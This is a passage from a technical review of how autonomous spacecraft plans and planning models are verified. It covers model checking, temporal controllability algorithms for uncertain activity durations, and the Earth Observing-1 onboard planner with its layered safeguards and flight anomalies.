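A complete search is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the model, a problem known as state explosion. If each of 100 activities can be waiting, running or finished, there are 3<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, before counting the battery or the data store. The rules exclude most of these, but a search of 2.5 billion states may still cover only a tiny part of the rest.

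Symbolic checkers such as SMV handle a whole set of states as one logical condition, such as "the heater is on and the store is not full", instead of visiting states one at a time. Pecheur reports that SMV processed a model of a plant for making propellant on Mars, with 10<sup>50</sup> states, in less than a minute. The model was for Livingstone, Remote Agent's fault-diagnosis program, and no state in it was more than three steps from the start. Symbolic checking can also suit planner models, because their rules are loose and allow many states at any moment. It does not work for every model, because the logical conditions can themselves become enormous.

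The Livingstone work also suggests what model checking adds after thorough testing. In *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan translated the Deep Space 1 diagnosis models, which were several thousand lines long, into input for SMV. They found several bugs, all minor, in these models, which had already been tested extensively. In much less thoroughly tested models of two mobile robots, they found several significant bugs, including component states that could never occur.

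When a model is too large for any checker, engineers have to simplify it, for example by checking four components instead of ten. Pecheur points out that a property can hold for four components and fail for five. He therefore sees model checking mainly as a way to find errors, much like testing, rather than as a way to prove a design correct.

### Adding time with UPPAAL

The mapping keeps the order of events but drops their durations. This allows more orderings, so SPIN may report an unsafe plan that the real durations would rule out. Without durations, some properties also can't be stated, such as a rule that the heater must run for 20 minutes. One remedy is to add a clock that ticks in fixed steps, but Simmons and colleagues found that this typically makes the state space explode.

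UPPAAL, a model checker from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, treats time as continuous and works with timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. It stores limits on the differences between clocks instead of trying each possible clock reading. These limits are the same kind of inequality that makes up a simple temporal network.

Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, wrote an algorithm that translates the constraints of Remote Agent's planner into this form:

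- Each timeline becomes an automaton, and each kind of token on it becomes a state.
- Each automaton has a clock that restarts whenever the state changes. A maximum duration limits how long the automaton can stay in a state, and a minimum duration limits how soon it can leave.
- A constraint between two timelines becomes a signal that makes both automata change state together.

The example is a rover that fetches a rock. The rover waits at its spacecraft for up to 10 units of time, travels for 5 to 20 and collects the rock for 3 to 9. When collecting ends, a signal changes the rock's state from "on the ground" to "with the rover". In the planner's plan, this happens after 8 to 39 units (0 + 5 + 3 at the earliest and 10 + 20 + 9 at the latest). UPPAAL found that the rover can get the rock, and printed the same sequence of states as the plan.

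Engineers can use UPPAAL to look for two kinds of defect. If it can reach a state where two incompatible conditions hold, such as "measuring" and "instrument cold", a constraint is missing. If it can never reach some condition, the constraints probably contradict one another. But the rover model had only six states, four for the rover and two for the rock, and Khatib and colleagues presented no defect from a flight model. They wrote that complete planner models were much too complex to translate, so engineers would have to build simplified ones first.

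Later work represented time in more detail. Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning* (2017), translated planning rules into a temporal logic whose variables can take any rational value. Their tool can check whether an activity can ever run and whether two activities can ever overlap. It proved that the activities could run in every domain model from a 2014 planning competition, but it still failed on planning problems of realistic size. No method can settle every question in this logic, so a search may also never finish.

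A domain model usually describes an activity as a single block, but the hardware and software can carry it out in more than one way. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) combines the planning rules with a timed automaton that models the vehicle. The method accepts a plan only if every way the vehicle could carry it out satisfies the safety properties. This moves part of the modelling problem into the automaton, which engineers must also get right.

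### Unsafe plans that no planner would produce

A model checker may also report a sequence that breaks the property but doesn't reach the goal, so a planner would never return it. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) gives the JPL data-buffer model as an example. Its planner had to schedule five data-producing activities, but the counterexample contained four, so any sound planner would have rejected it.

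Shrinah and Eder argue that such false alarms do harm, because designers may add constraints to remove them and so block plans the mission needs, or may overlook a real counterexample among the false ones. Their point about the buffer model seems right, but the counterexample did show that the rules let a data-consuming activity run when there was no data. A planner like Aspen, which searches only some of the possibilities, might spend its search on plans like that and fail to find a good one.

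Their solution is to search only for plans that reach the goal. If *p* is the safety property, *g* is the goal and F means "at some point", they ask the checker to prove

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*)

The formula means that no sequence both breaks the safety property and reaches the goal. Every step after the goal is reached is also blocked, because a planner would stop there.

They tried this on a standard planning problem about a cave diver, who uses one tank of oxygen for each swim and each photograph. The safety property is that the diver is never in the cave, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph a location and get out of the water. They ran four searches:

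| What the search required | Counterexample | Why a planner would not return it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a broken safety property | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded | There is no photograph |
| Also a photograph | The diver swims in with two tanks, takes the photograph and is stranded | The diver does not get out |
| Also a return to the surface | The diver finishes the dive, goes back in and is stranded | The plan would have ended after the first dive |
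| Also a stop at the goal | None, after a complete search | |

Each result covers only one starting state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder argue that engineers could repeat the search for each goal, since planners also work on one goal at a time and goals usually involve few conditions. That may be feasible for a vehicle with a short list of tasks, but it is harder for a satellite like Earth Observing-1, whose goals kept changing. The method also assumes that the planner never adds unnecessary activities, which is not true of all planners.

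Havelund and colleagues had avoided the same problem in their drilling example by searching for a plan in which transmission happened with no drilling before it. Since transmission was the goal, any counterexample would have been a complete plan. They warned that a planner's rules always allow some sequences that never reach the goal, and that engineers must word their properties to account for this.

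### Errors in the translation

A proof about the translated model holds for the domain model only if the translation is correct. Shrinah and Eder left the correctness of their translation to future work. Map does not translate the C++ functions that Aspen models can call, so a person has to rewrite them. In the drilling example, one such function calculated the power needed for a given depth, and a mistake in it would have changed which plans were possible in the SPIN model.

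If a translation mistake allows a plan that the original rules forbid, engineers will probably notice when they trace the counterexample back to those rules. But if the translation forbids an unsafe plan that the original rules allow, the checker reports no error, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, remove much of this risk when the question is whether a planning problem has no solution. They translate the problem into timed automata with a program that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. A second program, also proved correct, checks the model checker's result. Mission engineers could use the same approach for safety by adding the unsafe event to the goal and asking for a proof that the new problem has no solution. Shrinah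 and Eder already used a planner in this way, treating its failure to find a plan after a complete search as evidence of safety.

### Domain models written by language models

Researchers now also use language models to write domain models for robots. In *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025), a language model drafts the rules from its general knowledge, and a simulator runs the resulting plans. After each activity, the system compares the predicted effect with the simulated one. When they differ, a language model attributes the difference to the rules, the plan or the link to the robot's skills. The simulator does not check conditions that the language model has invented, so finding mistakes in those also depends on a language model.

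*UniDomain* (2025) uses a language model to draft rules from recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. A planner tries the rules on test problems and returns error messages for correcting them. Another language model then checks the plan for the hardest problem for steps that make no physical sense, such as picking up an object hidden behind another. Both systems check the rules through sample plans, so they can miss a bad plan outside the samples, as Remote Agent's tests did.

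*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests planning rules written by a language model on plans already known to be valid. A program called VAL checks whether each plan follows the rules. If one doesn't, the language model gets the error message and revises the rules.

This method finds rules that are too strict and activities with missing effects. It cannot find a missing requirement, because removing a requirement never makes a valid plan invalid. In the spectrometer example, Heat, Measure, Send is a valid plan whether or not Measure requires a warm instrument. To find that omission, engineers need an example of a bad plan that the rules should reject, or must search for one. A translator like Map could prepare generated domain models for such a search, as it does handwritten ones. Someone would still have to write the safety property,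 and if the same language model wrote it, it might omit the heating requirement there too.

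## Checking plans whose activity durations are uncertain

Even a domain model with no missing rules can only give a range for how long a drive takes, such as 30 to 60 minutes. The shortest-path test for simple temporal networks passes a plan if at least one combination of times within such ranges works, even if it depends on the drive ending at a convenient moment.

Suppose a rover's drive lasts 30 to 60 minutes. The rover must take a photograph 5 to 10 minutes after the drive ends, when the dust has settled. It must also start heating its arm 15 to 20 minutes before the drive ends, so that the arm is warm on arrival and the heater doesn't waste energy.

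Both activities pass the ordinary test. The limits on the drive form a loop of length 60 − 30 = 30, those on the photograph a loop of length 10 − 5 = 5, and those on the heater a loop of length 20 − 15 = 5. No loop is negative, so a schedule exists. For example, the heater starts at minute 27, the drive ends at minute 45 and the rover takes the photograph at minute 52. However, the executive can't make the drive end at minute 45. It can still time the photograph correctly on every sol, but it can't reliably time the heater.

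### Strong, dynamic and weak controllability

A simple temporal network with uncertainty is an ordinary simple temporal network with added *contingent links*, which represent activities of uncertain length. *A note on speeding up DC-checking for STNUs* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2021) defines a contingent link as a starting event, an ending event, and the shortest and longest possible times between them. The executive chooses when the activity starts but can only observe when it ends. It also chooses the times of all the other events and must satisfy all the other constraints. The network contains no information about which durations are more likely.

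Such a network can have three properties:

- **Strong controllability:** one fixed schedule works, whatever the durations turn out to be.
- **Dynamic controllability:** the executive has a strategy that always works and that relies only on durations it has already observed.
- **Weak controllability:** for every combination of durations there is a schedule that works, but choosing it may require knowing the durations in advance.

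Every strongly controllable plan is also dynamically controllable, and every dynamically controllable plan is also weakly controllable. Comparing the shortest drive with the longest is enough to sort the activities in the example. Times in the table are in minutes from the start of the drive, and the table adds a second photograph with a looser limit.

| Activity | Permitted time | If the drive lasts 30 minutes | If the drive lasts 60 minutes | Strongest property |
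|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 5 to 10 minutes after the drive | 35 to 40 | 65 to 70 | Dynamic |
| Heater | 15 to 20 minutes before the drive ends | 10 to 15 | 40 to 45 | Weak |
| Looser photograph | 5 to 40 minutes after the drive | 35 to 70 | 65 to 100 | Strong |

The rover can take the looser photograph at minute 67 on every sol without checking whether the drive has ended. A mission needs start times that work on every sol if its command sequences start activities at fixed clock times or its executive can't detect the end of a drive. No fixed time works for the first photograph, because its two ranges don't overlap, but the executive can wait for the drive to end and then count off, say, seven minutes.

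For every possible drive length there is a right time to start the heater, but the executive can't determine it in time. If the drive is going to end at minute 30, the heater must be on by minute 15. No drive ends that early, so at minute 15 the executive has no new information about how long this one will last. If it starts the heater then and the drive lasts an hour, the heater has started 45 minutes before the end instead of 15 to 20. If it waits, the heater starts too late for a 30-minute drive.

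### The reduction rules

Thierry Vidal and Hélène Fargier had defined the three properties by 1999. Dynamic controllability was the most useful and the hardest to analyse. *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty* (Morris, Muscettola and Vidal, 2001) showed that, unexpectedly, a computer can test for it efficiently.

Their algorithm takes each contingent link together with one other event and works out whether that event can happen before the uncertain ending. Let the drive last between *x* and *y* minutes, and let the other event happen between *u* and *v* minutes before the drive ends, where a negative number means after the end. There are three cases:

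1. The event always comes after the end (*v* < 0). By then the executive knows how long the drive took, so the algorithm adds nothing. The photograph is in this case, with *u* = −10 and *v* = −5.
2. The event never comes after the end (*u* ≥ 0). The executive must choose its time without knowing how long the drive will take, so the time has to suit both the shortest and the longest drive. Counted from the start of the drive, it can be no earlier than *y* − *v* and no later than *x* − *u*. For the heater, this means no earlier than 60 − 20 = 40 and no later than 30 − 15 = 15, which is impossible.
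3. The event can come before or after the end (*u* < 0 and *v* ≥ 0). The algorithm adds a *wait*: the event must not happen until the drive has ended or *y* − *v* minutes have passed, whichever comes first.

The wait is the new idea, because no ordinary minimum or maximum delay can express it. Suppose a drive takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the rover must start warming its drill at most 10 minutes before the drive ends and at most 15 minutes after. No fixed start time works, because a 60-minute drive requires starting at minute 50 or later and a 30-minute drive requires starting by minute 45. The algorithm adds a wait of 60 − 10 = 50 minutes, which means the executive must not start warming until minute 50 or the end of the drive, whichever comes first. If the rover is still driving at minute 50, at most 10 minutes remain, so the executive can safely start warming. If the drive ends at minute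 35, the executive can start at any time from then until minute 50.

Waits also affect earlier events. If the rover must switch on the drill's electronics no more than 12 minutes before the warming starts, it must also wait to switch them on until the drive ends or until minute 38. Otherwise the executive might have to start warming too early to meet the 12-minute limit. If a wait is no longer than the shortest possible drive, the algorithm replaces it with an ordinary minimum delay, because the drive can't end before the wait does.

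The algorithm then recalculates the shortest paths with the new constraints, which may produce more constraints. It repeats this until nothing changes, in which case the plan is dynamically controllable, or until it finds a contradiction. A contradiction can be a negative loop or a constraint that would shorten the range of a contingent link. For example, if the rover has to be parked by minute 50 for a radio pass, the plan works only if the drive takes at most 50 minutes, and the executive can't guarantee that.

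The 2001 definition of a dynamic strategy didn't completely rule out advance knowledge of future events, so some of the rules were unsound under it. A stricter definition in 2009 fixed this, and the original proof then needed only small changes.

### What a failed check shows

In 2005 Morris and Muscettola rewrote the rules so that they combine arrows in the network's graph, which makes a failure easy to trace. Call the start of the drive S, its end E and the start of heating H. The rules derive two new arrows between S and H:

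| Reasoning | Arrow | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Heating starts at least 15 minutes before E, and E may come at minute 30 | S to H | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Heating starts at most 20 minutes before E, and E may come at minute 60 | H to S | 20 − 60 = −40 |

Together they form a loop of length 15 − 40 = −25. (The second arrow is strictly a wait, which would end early if the drive ended. The heater has to start before the drive ends, so here the wait acts as a fixed minimum delay.)

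The engineer learns from this loop which constraints conflict and by how much. The heater's permitted range is 5 minutes wide and the drive's is 30 minutes wide, so the shortfall is 25 minutes. The engineer can widen the heater's range to between 15 and 45 minutes before the drive ends, in which case heating always starts at minute 15. A shorter or more predictable drive would also help if its range were only 5 minutes wide.

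A third option is to give the executive an event to observe during the drive. If the drive's last leg takes 15 to 20 minutes, the heater can start when that leg starts, however long the earlier legs took. Engineers already break drives into short steps with a check after each, so this may require little extra work.

A failed check means that no strategy can guarantee success for every duration in the ranges. The plan may still succeed during execution, and an engineer might accept the risk for an unimportant activity.

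### From the fifth power to the cube

The first algorithm ran in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that its running time could depend on the size of the numbers in the plan as well as on the number of events. A plan with times in seconds might therefore take longer to check than the same plan in minutes. Later algorithms removed the dependence on the size of the numbers and then reduced the running time further. In the table, *n* is the number of events, *m* the number of constraints and *k* the number of contingent links.

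| Year | Algorithm | Worst-case growth in running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Morris, Muscettola and Vidal | Pseudo-polynomial |
| 2005 | Morris and Muscettola | *n*<sup>5</sup> |
| 2006 | Morris | *n*<sup>4</sup> |
| 2014 | Morris | *n*<sup>3</sup> |
| 2018 | Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi | *mn* + *k*<sup>2</sup>*n* + *kn* log *n* |

Morris (2006) established the fourth-power bound in *A Structural Characterization of Temporal Dynamic Controllability*, using a new way to analyse loops in the graph. *Classical Dynamic Controllability* (2014) later showed that the 2001 algorithm can match that bound by stopping earlier, because many of the constraints it derives don't affect the answer. Hunsberger and Posenato give the bounds for 2014 and 2018.

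A plan with 100 activities has about 200 events, because each activity has a start and an end. Ignoring constant factors, the fifth-power bound for such a plan is 320 billion steps, the fourth-power bound is 1.6 billion and the cubic bound is 8 million. If the plan has 600 constraints and only 10 activities of uncertain length, the 2018 bound is about 155,000 steps.

The cubic algorithm works backwards from each event that has a negative arrow pointing to it, usually one that another event must follow after a minimum delay. It adds up the lengths of arrows until the total is no longer negative, then stores the result as a new arrow. There are at most *n* such events, and each search adds at most *n* arrows. If a search reaches another such event that the algorithm hasn't processed, the search pauses until the algorithm has processed that event.

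In the heater example, the algorithm splits the drive into a fixed part of 30 minutes and an uncertain part of 0 to 30 minutes. Call the moment between the two parts M. The check then runs as follows:

1. The search starts at H and goes back through E, the end of the drive, to M. The total is −15, which is still negative.
2. M also has a negative arrow pointing to it, from E. The algorithm pauses the search from H and starts one from M.
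3. The search from M goes back through E to H. The total is 20 − 30 = −10.
4. H is the event whose search is on hold, so neither search can finish, and the algorithm reports that the plan is not dynamically controllable.

The two totals add up to −25, the same shortfall as before.

### Run times

Hunsberger and Posenato timed the 2014 and 2018 algorithms against their own faster version of the 2018 one. They generated random networks of 500 to 2,500 events, with one contingent link for every ten events. They modeled each network on a business process in which five workers carry out sequences of tasks and sometimes have to coordinate. For each size, they made 200 networks that were dynamically controllable and 200 that were not.

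On the controllable networks with 2,500 events and 250 contingent links, the 2014 algorithm took about 247 seconds on average and the new version about 17 seconds. The new version was faster mainly because it stored fewer arrows. It added fewer than 0.4 arrows for every arrow in the original network, while the two older algorithms added between 20 and 80. Uncontrollable networks generally took less time, because an algorithm can stop at the first contradiction.

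These are not rover problems, and a rover's plan may be structured differently, but it would usually be much smaller. If computing time grows with the cube of the number of events, the 2014 algorithm would need roughly a tenth of a second to check a plan with 200 events on the same 3.5 GHz processor. A rover's computer is far slower, but a team on Earth could run the check after every edit to the plan. Computing time therefore doesn't seem to be what keeps missions from using the algorithm.

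### Probabilities, shared resources and late observations

A yes-or-no answer is often too crude. Suppose that, judging by past drives, 35 percent of drives end between minutes 40 and 45 and no other five-minute period is as likely. The executive's best option is to start the heater at minute 25, which works 35 percent of the time. A photograph at a fixed time also works on at most 35 percent of sols, but one timed from the end of the drive works on all of them. The heater and the fixed-time photograph both fail their checks, but only the photograph is easy to fix.

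Saint-Guillain, Stegun Vaquero and colleagues (2020) calculate the probability that a whole plan succeeds in *Robustness Computation of Dynamic Controllability in Probabilistic Temporal Networks with Ordinary Distributions*. They replace each range of durations with a probability distribution, which can have any shape, including a lopsided one with a long tail of slow drives. The calculation is exact for a fixed rule by which the executive reacts to events. Several of the researchers worked at JPL, and their test cases included the Mars 2020 mission, which landed Perseverance.

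The result depends on the chosen rule, so a low probability may reflect a poor rule rather than a poor plan. In *Probabilistic Temporal Networks with Ordinary Distributions*, Saint-Guillain, Vaquero and colleagues extended the method to a plan's expected value, which matters when some activities are worth much more than others. They also proposed finer levels within dynamic controllability, since a strategy may exist in theory but be impractical to compute.

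Boerkoel and colleagues (2020) addressed the same weakness in a different way. They pointed out that the three properties give no systematic way to tell how far an uncontrollable plan is from being controllable, and proposed ways to measure that distance. The distance is easy to see in the heater example but not in a plan with many overlapping loops.

A temporal network also leaves out energy and equipment that activities share. Schedulers commonly deal with this by fixing the order in which activities use a shared resource, since an order is itself a time constraint. If the photograph and the drill warming need the same power line, the scheduler can require the photograph to finish before warming starts, then repeat the check. If the photograph takes 2 minutes, warming can start 7 minutes after the drive, within its 15-minute limit. A 12-minute series of photographs would delay warming until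 at least 17 minutes after the drive, and the plan would fail. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) combines such orderings with a dynamic controllability check and an algorithm that sets activity times during execution. It was apparently the first work to do so for projects with limited resources, random durations and maximum delays.

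The standard algorithms assume that the executive learns immediately when an activity ends and can react at once. On a spacecraft it may learn late, for example because a program checks the wheels only every few minutes. If the executive always learns of the end of the drive 8 minutes late, it has 2 minutes left to take the photograph. With a delay of 11 minutes, the photograph is always too late. If the delay varies between 0 and 4 minutes, the executive must take the photograph 5 to 6 minutes after it learns that the drive has ended. If the executive never learns when activities end, only a strongly controllable plan is safe. Much of the research covers only the cases in which the executive observes every ending at once or observes none.

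### Durations outside their range

A controllability check's guarantee holds only if every duration stays within the range chosen for it. The Remote Agent testers set a limit of 20 minutes for a turn, which proved far too low. A check that used this limit would have passed plans that could fail in flight.

An overrun harms some plans more than others. If the drive takes 65 minutes instead of 60, the photograph is unaffected, because the executive times it from the actual end of the drive. But the executive starts warming the drill at minute 50, assuming that at most 10 minutes of driving remain. Warming then begins 15 minutes before the drive ends, which breaks the limit. A wait can fail when an activity runs longer than the maximum duration used to set the wait, so an engineer reviewing a plan that has passed the check should look at the waits first.

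Wider ranges make an overrun less likely but use up time. If the engineer allows for a 90-minute drive, the wait for the drill grows from 50 minutes to 80. On a 60-minute drive, the executive would start warming when the drive ends instead of 10 minutes before. Wider ranges also cause the check to reject more plans. Narrow ranges carry a risk that adds up over a plan. If each of ten independent activities stays within its range 99 percent of the time, all ten do so only about 90 percent of the time.

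For some plans the check gives the same answer as simple worst-case planning. If a rover drives for 30 to 60 minutes and then takes images for 20 to 30 minutes, it needs 90 minutes before a radio pass, whatever strategy it uses. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) gives a general form of this result for factory jobs with deadlines. It starts from each job's shortest possible time and finds the smallest amount of extra time that is safe when every job gets the same amount. This equals the largest total overrun that any single job could have. For the rover, it is 30 + 10 = 40 minutes on top of the shortest time of 50. The check is more useful when activities have both an earliest and a latest time, because adding margin to meet one limit can break the other.

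Engineers can also check which duration ranges matter most. *Constraint-Based Brittleness Analysis of Task Networks for Planetary Rovers* (Vaquero, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) describes a way to list the activities that would break a constraint if their durations changed by a modest amount. The method covers any type of constraint, including those unrelated to time. An engineer could use the list to decide where a better duration estimate or more margin would be worth the effort.

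### Use on missions

There appears to be no published evidence that any flown mission has checked its plans for dynamic controllability in operations. Remote Agent flew two years before the 2001 algorithm appeared. According to Morris's *The Mathematics of Dispatchability, Revisited*, the experiment did prompt related work on how an executive can keep up with a flexible plan. Each time an event happens, the permitted times of later events change, and recalculating all of them could take too long. Researchers showed that any consistent network can be rewritten so that, when an event happens, the executive has to update only the events directly connected to it. In 2014 Morris linked this result to dynamic controllability: a plan is dynamically controllable if its rewritten form, including its waits, still works for every possible set of durations.

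JPL has come closest to operational use. Its researchers tested a related analysis on the typical daily plans they were preparing for Perseverance, and were evaluating it for use in operating the rover. The analysis looks for weaknesses in a plan's timing but does not prove that a strategy exists. In practice, Perseverance relies on margins and on an onboard scheduler that recalculates start times when activities finish early or late.

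Rescheduling works well for an activity like the photograph, because a scheduler that runs when the drive ends has all the information it needs. It doesn't work for the heater, because at minute 15 there is no way to tell whether the drive will end at minute 30 or minute 60. The mission would have to start heating at minute 15 every time and use up to 25 extra minutes of power.

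## Onboard planning on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, 2003 to 2017

Before Perseverance adopted onboard replanning, JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft software used it on Earth Observing-1 from 2003 to 2017. Havelund and colleagues searched this satellite's domain model with SPIN. NASA had launched the satellite in November 2000 to test new cameras, and its main mission was over by 2002. It was therefore a good place to try risky software, although NASA still wanted to avoid losing a mission that had cost more than $100 million.

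### From an image to a new plan

The software had three parts: a set of image-analysis programs, a planner called CASPER and an executive called SCL. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, use the volcano Etna to explain how they worked together:

1. Operators sent up a list of targets that included Etna, and a table of the times when the satellite would pass over each one.
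2. CASPER planned the observation, including the turn towards the volcano, the recording and the transmission to Earth.
3. SCL expanded each planned activity into commands for the flight software.
4. An analysis program read 12 of the image's 220 colour bands and looked for pixels hot enough to be lava.
5. If it found new activity, it gave CASPER the goal of photographing Etna again. If not, the satellite did not send the image down.

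Other programs looked for floods, ice and cloud. On 17 March 2004 the software ran its cloud detector on an image of the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado and then chose Port-au-Prince as its next target. Operators had previously picked targets 7 to 14 days ahead.

### How CASPER repairs a plan

Remote Agent's planner built a complete plan for a fixed period. CASPER always has a plan and keeps changing it, by a method called iterative repair. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000), in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, describe a cycle that starts whenever something changes, such as a goal, a sensor reading or the end time of an activity:

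1. CASPER enters the change in the plan.
2. It recalculates the later states and resources, and lists the conflicts, which are the places where the plan now breaks a constraint.
3. It picks one conflict and tries one change that might remove it, such as moving, adding or deleting an activity.
4. It recalculates and repeats until no conflicts remain.

The satellite's recorder held five images. Suppose, for example, that the plan already includes five images before the next transmission to Earth, and the analysis program requests a sixth, of Etna. The recorder would overflow, so CASPER must resolve a conflict in the plan. It can't move the Etna image, because the satellite passes over the volcano at a fixed time. It can add an earlier transmission, but that may overlap with another image and cause a new conflict. It can also delete the least important image, which resolves the conflict immediately.

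CASPER uses rules of thumb to choose among such changes and does not try every combination, so it may delete an image that a more thorough search could have kept. The simpler search allows it to run on a slow computer. The software had about 4 million instructions per second to itself, far less than a desktop computer of the time.

CASPER also had too little memory to store a week's plan in detail. The week's roughly 7,800 activities would have taken 224 megabytes, and CASPER had 32. It therefore kept a rough plan for the week and filled in the details only about six hours ahead.

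CASPER keeps changing its plan, so it locks every activity that is due to begin very soon. This prevents it from changing an activity that the executive, SCL, is already starting. On 1 April 2004, a timing bug made it look as if the software had failed to prepare an image for analysis. CASPER removed an analysis scheduled for an hour later, but could not remove one due immediately that it had already locked. SCL blocked the locked analysis because its own check showed that the image was not ready.

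### One hazard, layer by layer

The satellite opened its instrument covers to take pictures of the ground. If it turned with the covers open, it could expose the instruments to the sun. Nearly every part of the system had a safeguard against this hazard, and *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) lists them.

Operations staff checked which way the satellite would be pointing whenever the covers were open. CASPER's domain model then allowed turns only when CASPER predicted the covers would be closed, but a cover might not close on time.

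SCL used the latest telemetry to check again just before it sent each command. If the covers were open, it would not run the script that turned the satellite.

SCL's commands then had to go through a small program called the flight software bridge, which accepted only a specified set of messages and turned each into a flight software command. The bridge could not exclude this hazard, because taking pictures requires both turning the spacecraft and opening the covers. Operators could also use the bridge to cut off all the software's commands.

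The last safeguard was the flight software's fault protection, which existed before the experiment and treated commands from SCL like commands from Earth. If the satellite pointed near the sun with its covers open, fault protection would put it in a safe mode. The team did not want to rely on this, since no fault protection is perfect.

The planner's safeguard failed on 19 June 2005. While trying to resolve a conflict between two overlapping observations, CASPER left the plan with an activity to open the covers but not the matching one to close them. The next command was to turn the satellite back towards Earth. SCL detected that the covers were open and closed them before allowing the turn.

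The layers were less independent than this suggests, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's domain model. Anything omitted from the model would also be missing from those checks. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) includes an example in which a comment says an instrument's cover must be open, but both the model and the check generated from it require the cover to be closed. The comment may be wrong, but a mistake in the model would have passed into the check in the same way.

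SCL also skipped some checks. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, telemetry sometimes arrived too slowly for SCL to check a command in time. The team removed checks altogether for several time-critical commands, so SCL issued them much as an ordinary command sequence would.

### Where the constraints came from

The team wrote the domain models for a satellite that people had been operating for about three years, so it could start from their records. It went through the following steps:

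1. Engineers studied past observations to see which activities each one needed.
2. They took limits from the operating procedures. For heat reasons, for example, one instrument could stay on for at most 19 minutes and the other for at most 60.
3. They read the list of conditions that triggered the satellite's fault protection, and reasoned that no acceptable plan should trigger any of them.
4. They had CASPER plan observations that the operators had already carried out, and compared its commands with the operators' own. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint.
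5. Satellite engineers and operators reviewed the models line by line around a table.

Specialists in each part of the satellite, such as power or pointing, then read the list of commands the software could send and worked out what harm each might do. For each hazard they proposed safeguards in operations, CASPER, SCL and the flight software, and the team built all those that took only reasonable effort.

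The comparison in step 4 is especially useful because it tests the model against something its writers did not produce, but it can reveal only constraints that mattered in past observations. The specialists' review was meant to find the others.

### Three sets of tests

Each test covered seven days of operations. Its settings included the satellite's initial state, the number of targets and the times of ground contacts. Cichy and colleagues calculated that even if each setting had only two possible values, trying every combination would take more than 68 billion tests of a few hours each.

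Like the Remote Agent testers, they started from a normal scenario and varied it. For each setting they defined a normal value, a range of unusual but acceptable values, and extreme values that would probably cause a failure. They then built three sets:

- **Baseline tests** ran the expected mission with the expected values. The team knew this scenario well, so it could easily trace any failure to its cause.
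- **Stochastic tests** drew each value at random from a bell curve around the normal value. About 95 percent of the draws were normal or acceptable, and the team could shift the curves to get more extreme ones.
- **Environmental tests** also changed things while the plan was running. The simulator could make an activity's result differ from the prediction, or alter the satellite's state at a moment unrelated to any command.

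A simulator checked the results against the constraints in CASPER's model, so it could not detect errors in the model itself, the same weakness as in Remote Agent's automatically generated oracle. The team therefore added a separate safety monitor, developed without the CASPER or SCL models, that read the actual commands and tracked the satellite's state. For the sun hazard, such a monitor only has to record whether the covers are open and report any turn made while they are.

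Cichy and colleagues report that the team simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months, which is at least 310 week-long tests. They don't say how many tests were in each set or list the faults they found. JPL also planned about 150 tests that each changed a single setting. Testing every pair of values separately would have taken 17,575 more tests, so the team planned to use Remote Agent's method to cover the pairs in fewer than 100.

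Before a version of the software could fly, it had to run without a failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on single-board computers that ran the satellite's operating system, and a week on copies of its flight computer. The simulated year amounted to only 52 week-long tests, and software that failed in 5.6 percent of weeks would still pass all of them about one time in 20. The tests also measured reliability only in simulation, and the simulators turned out to be wrong in several ways.

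### The record in flight

The team handed over control gradually. In July 2003 the satellite ran plans that CASPER had made on the ground, and in January 2004 CASPER planned its first observation on board. By 14 May 2004 the software had passed all 20 of its flight experiments, five each for taking images, sending them to Earth, discarding or summarising data, and choosing a new target. From January 2005 it operated the satellite around the clock, and by August it had made more than 3,000 observations.

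By July 2005 there had been about 25 anomalies in 22 months, and the mission had lost images in four of them. JPL attributes the largest share to errors in the models. Of the 14 cases it describes in detail, it labels six as software errors, five as modelling errors and three as operators' mistakes.

Tests had missed several of the errors because the ground equipment lacked a part. In July 2004, SCL did not switch on the satellite's high-speed transmitter because it first checked for current and voltage levels that occur only once the transmitter is on. The check had always passed on the testbed, which had no transmitter and whose simulator always reported the levels for one that was already running. Operators sent the images down by hand. No images were lost, because SCL's model required a successful transmission before erasing the recorder, so SCL had not erased it.

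The model was too strict in that case and again in January 2005, when operators switched on the transmitter for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's next planned contact began by switching the transmitter on, and the model did not allow switching on something that was already on, so CASPER deleted the contact. In both cases the team fixed the problem by removing the constraint. Overly strict rules can make a mission lose data, but missing rules are more dangerous, and harder to notice because nothing stops working.

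The most damaging planning error occurred in February 2005, when CASPER tried to separate two overlapping observations and left the satellite in an unusual state that it couldn't correct by itself. Every later observation conflicted with that state, so CASPER deleted them one after another, and 11 were lost. The team developed a patch, but overlapping observations also caused the error with the covers four months later.

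Running the software on the recorder's processor instead of the main one limited the damage from another kind of fault. In November 2003 the new software used so much processor time that a routine memory check could not run, and the recorder's processor restarted during an observation. The main computer's fault protection then switched the recorder off.

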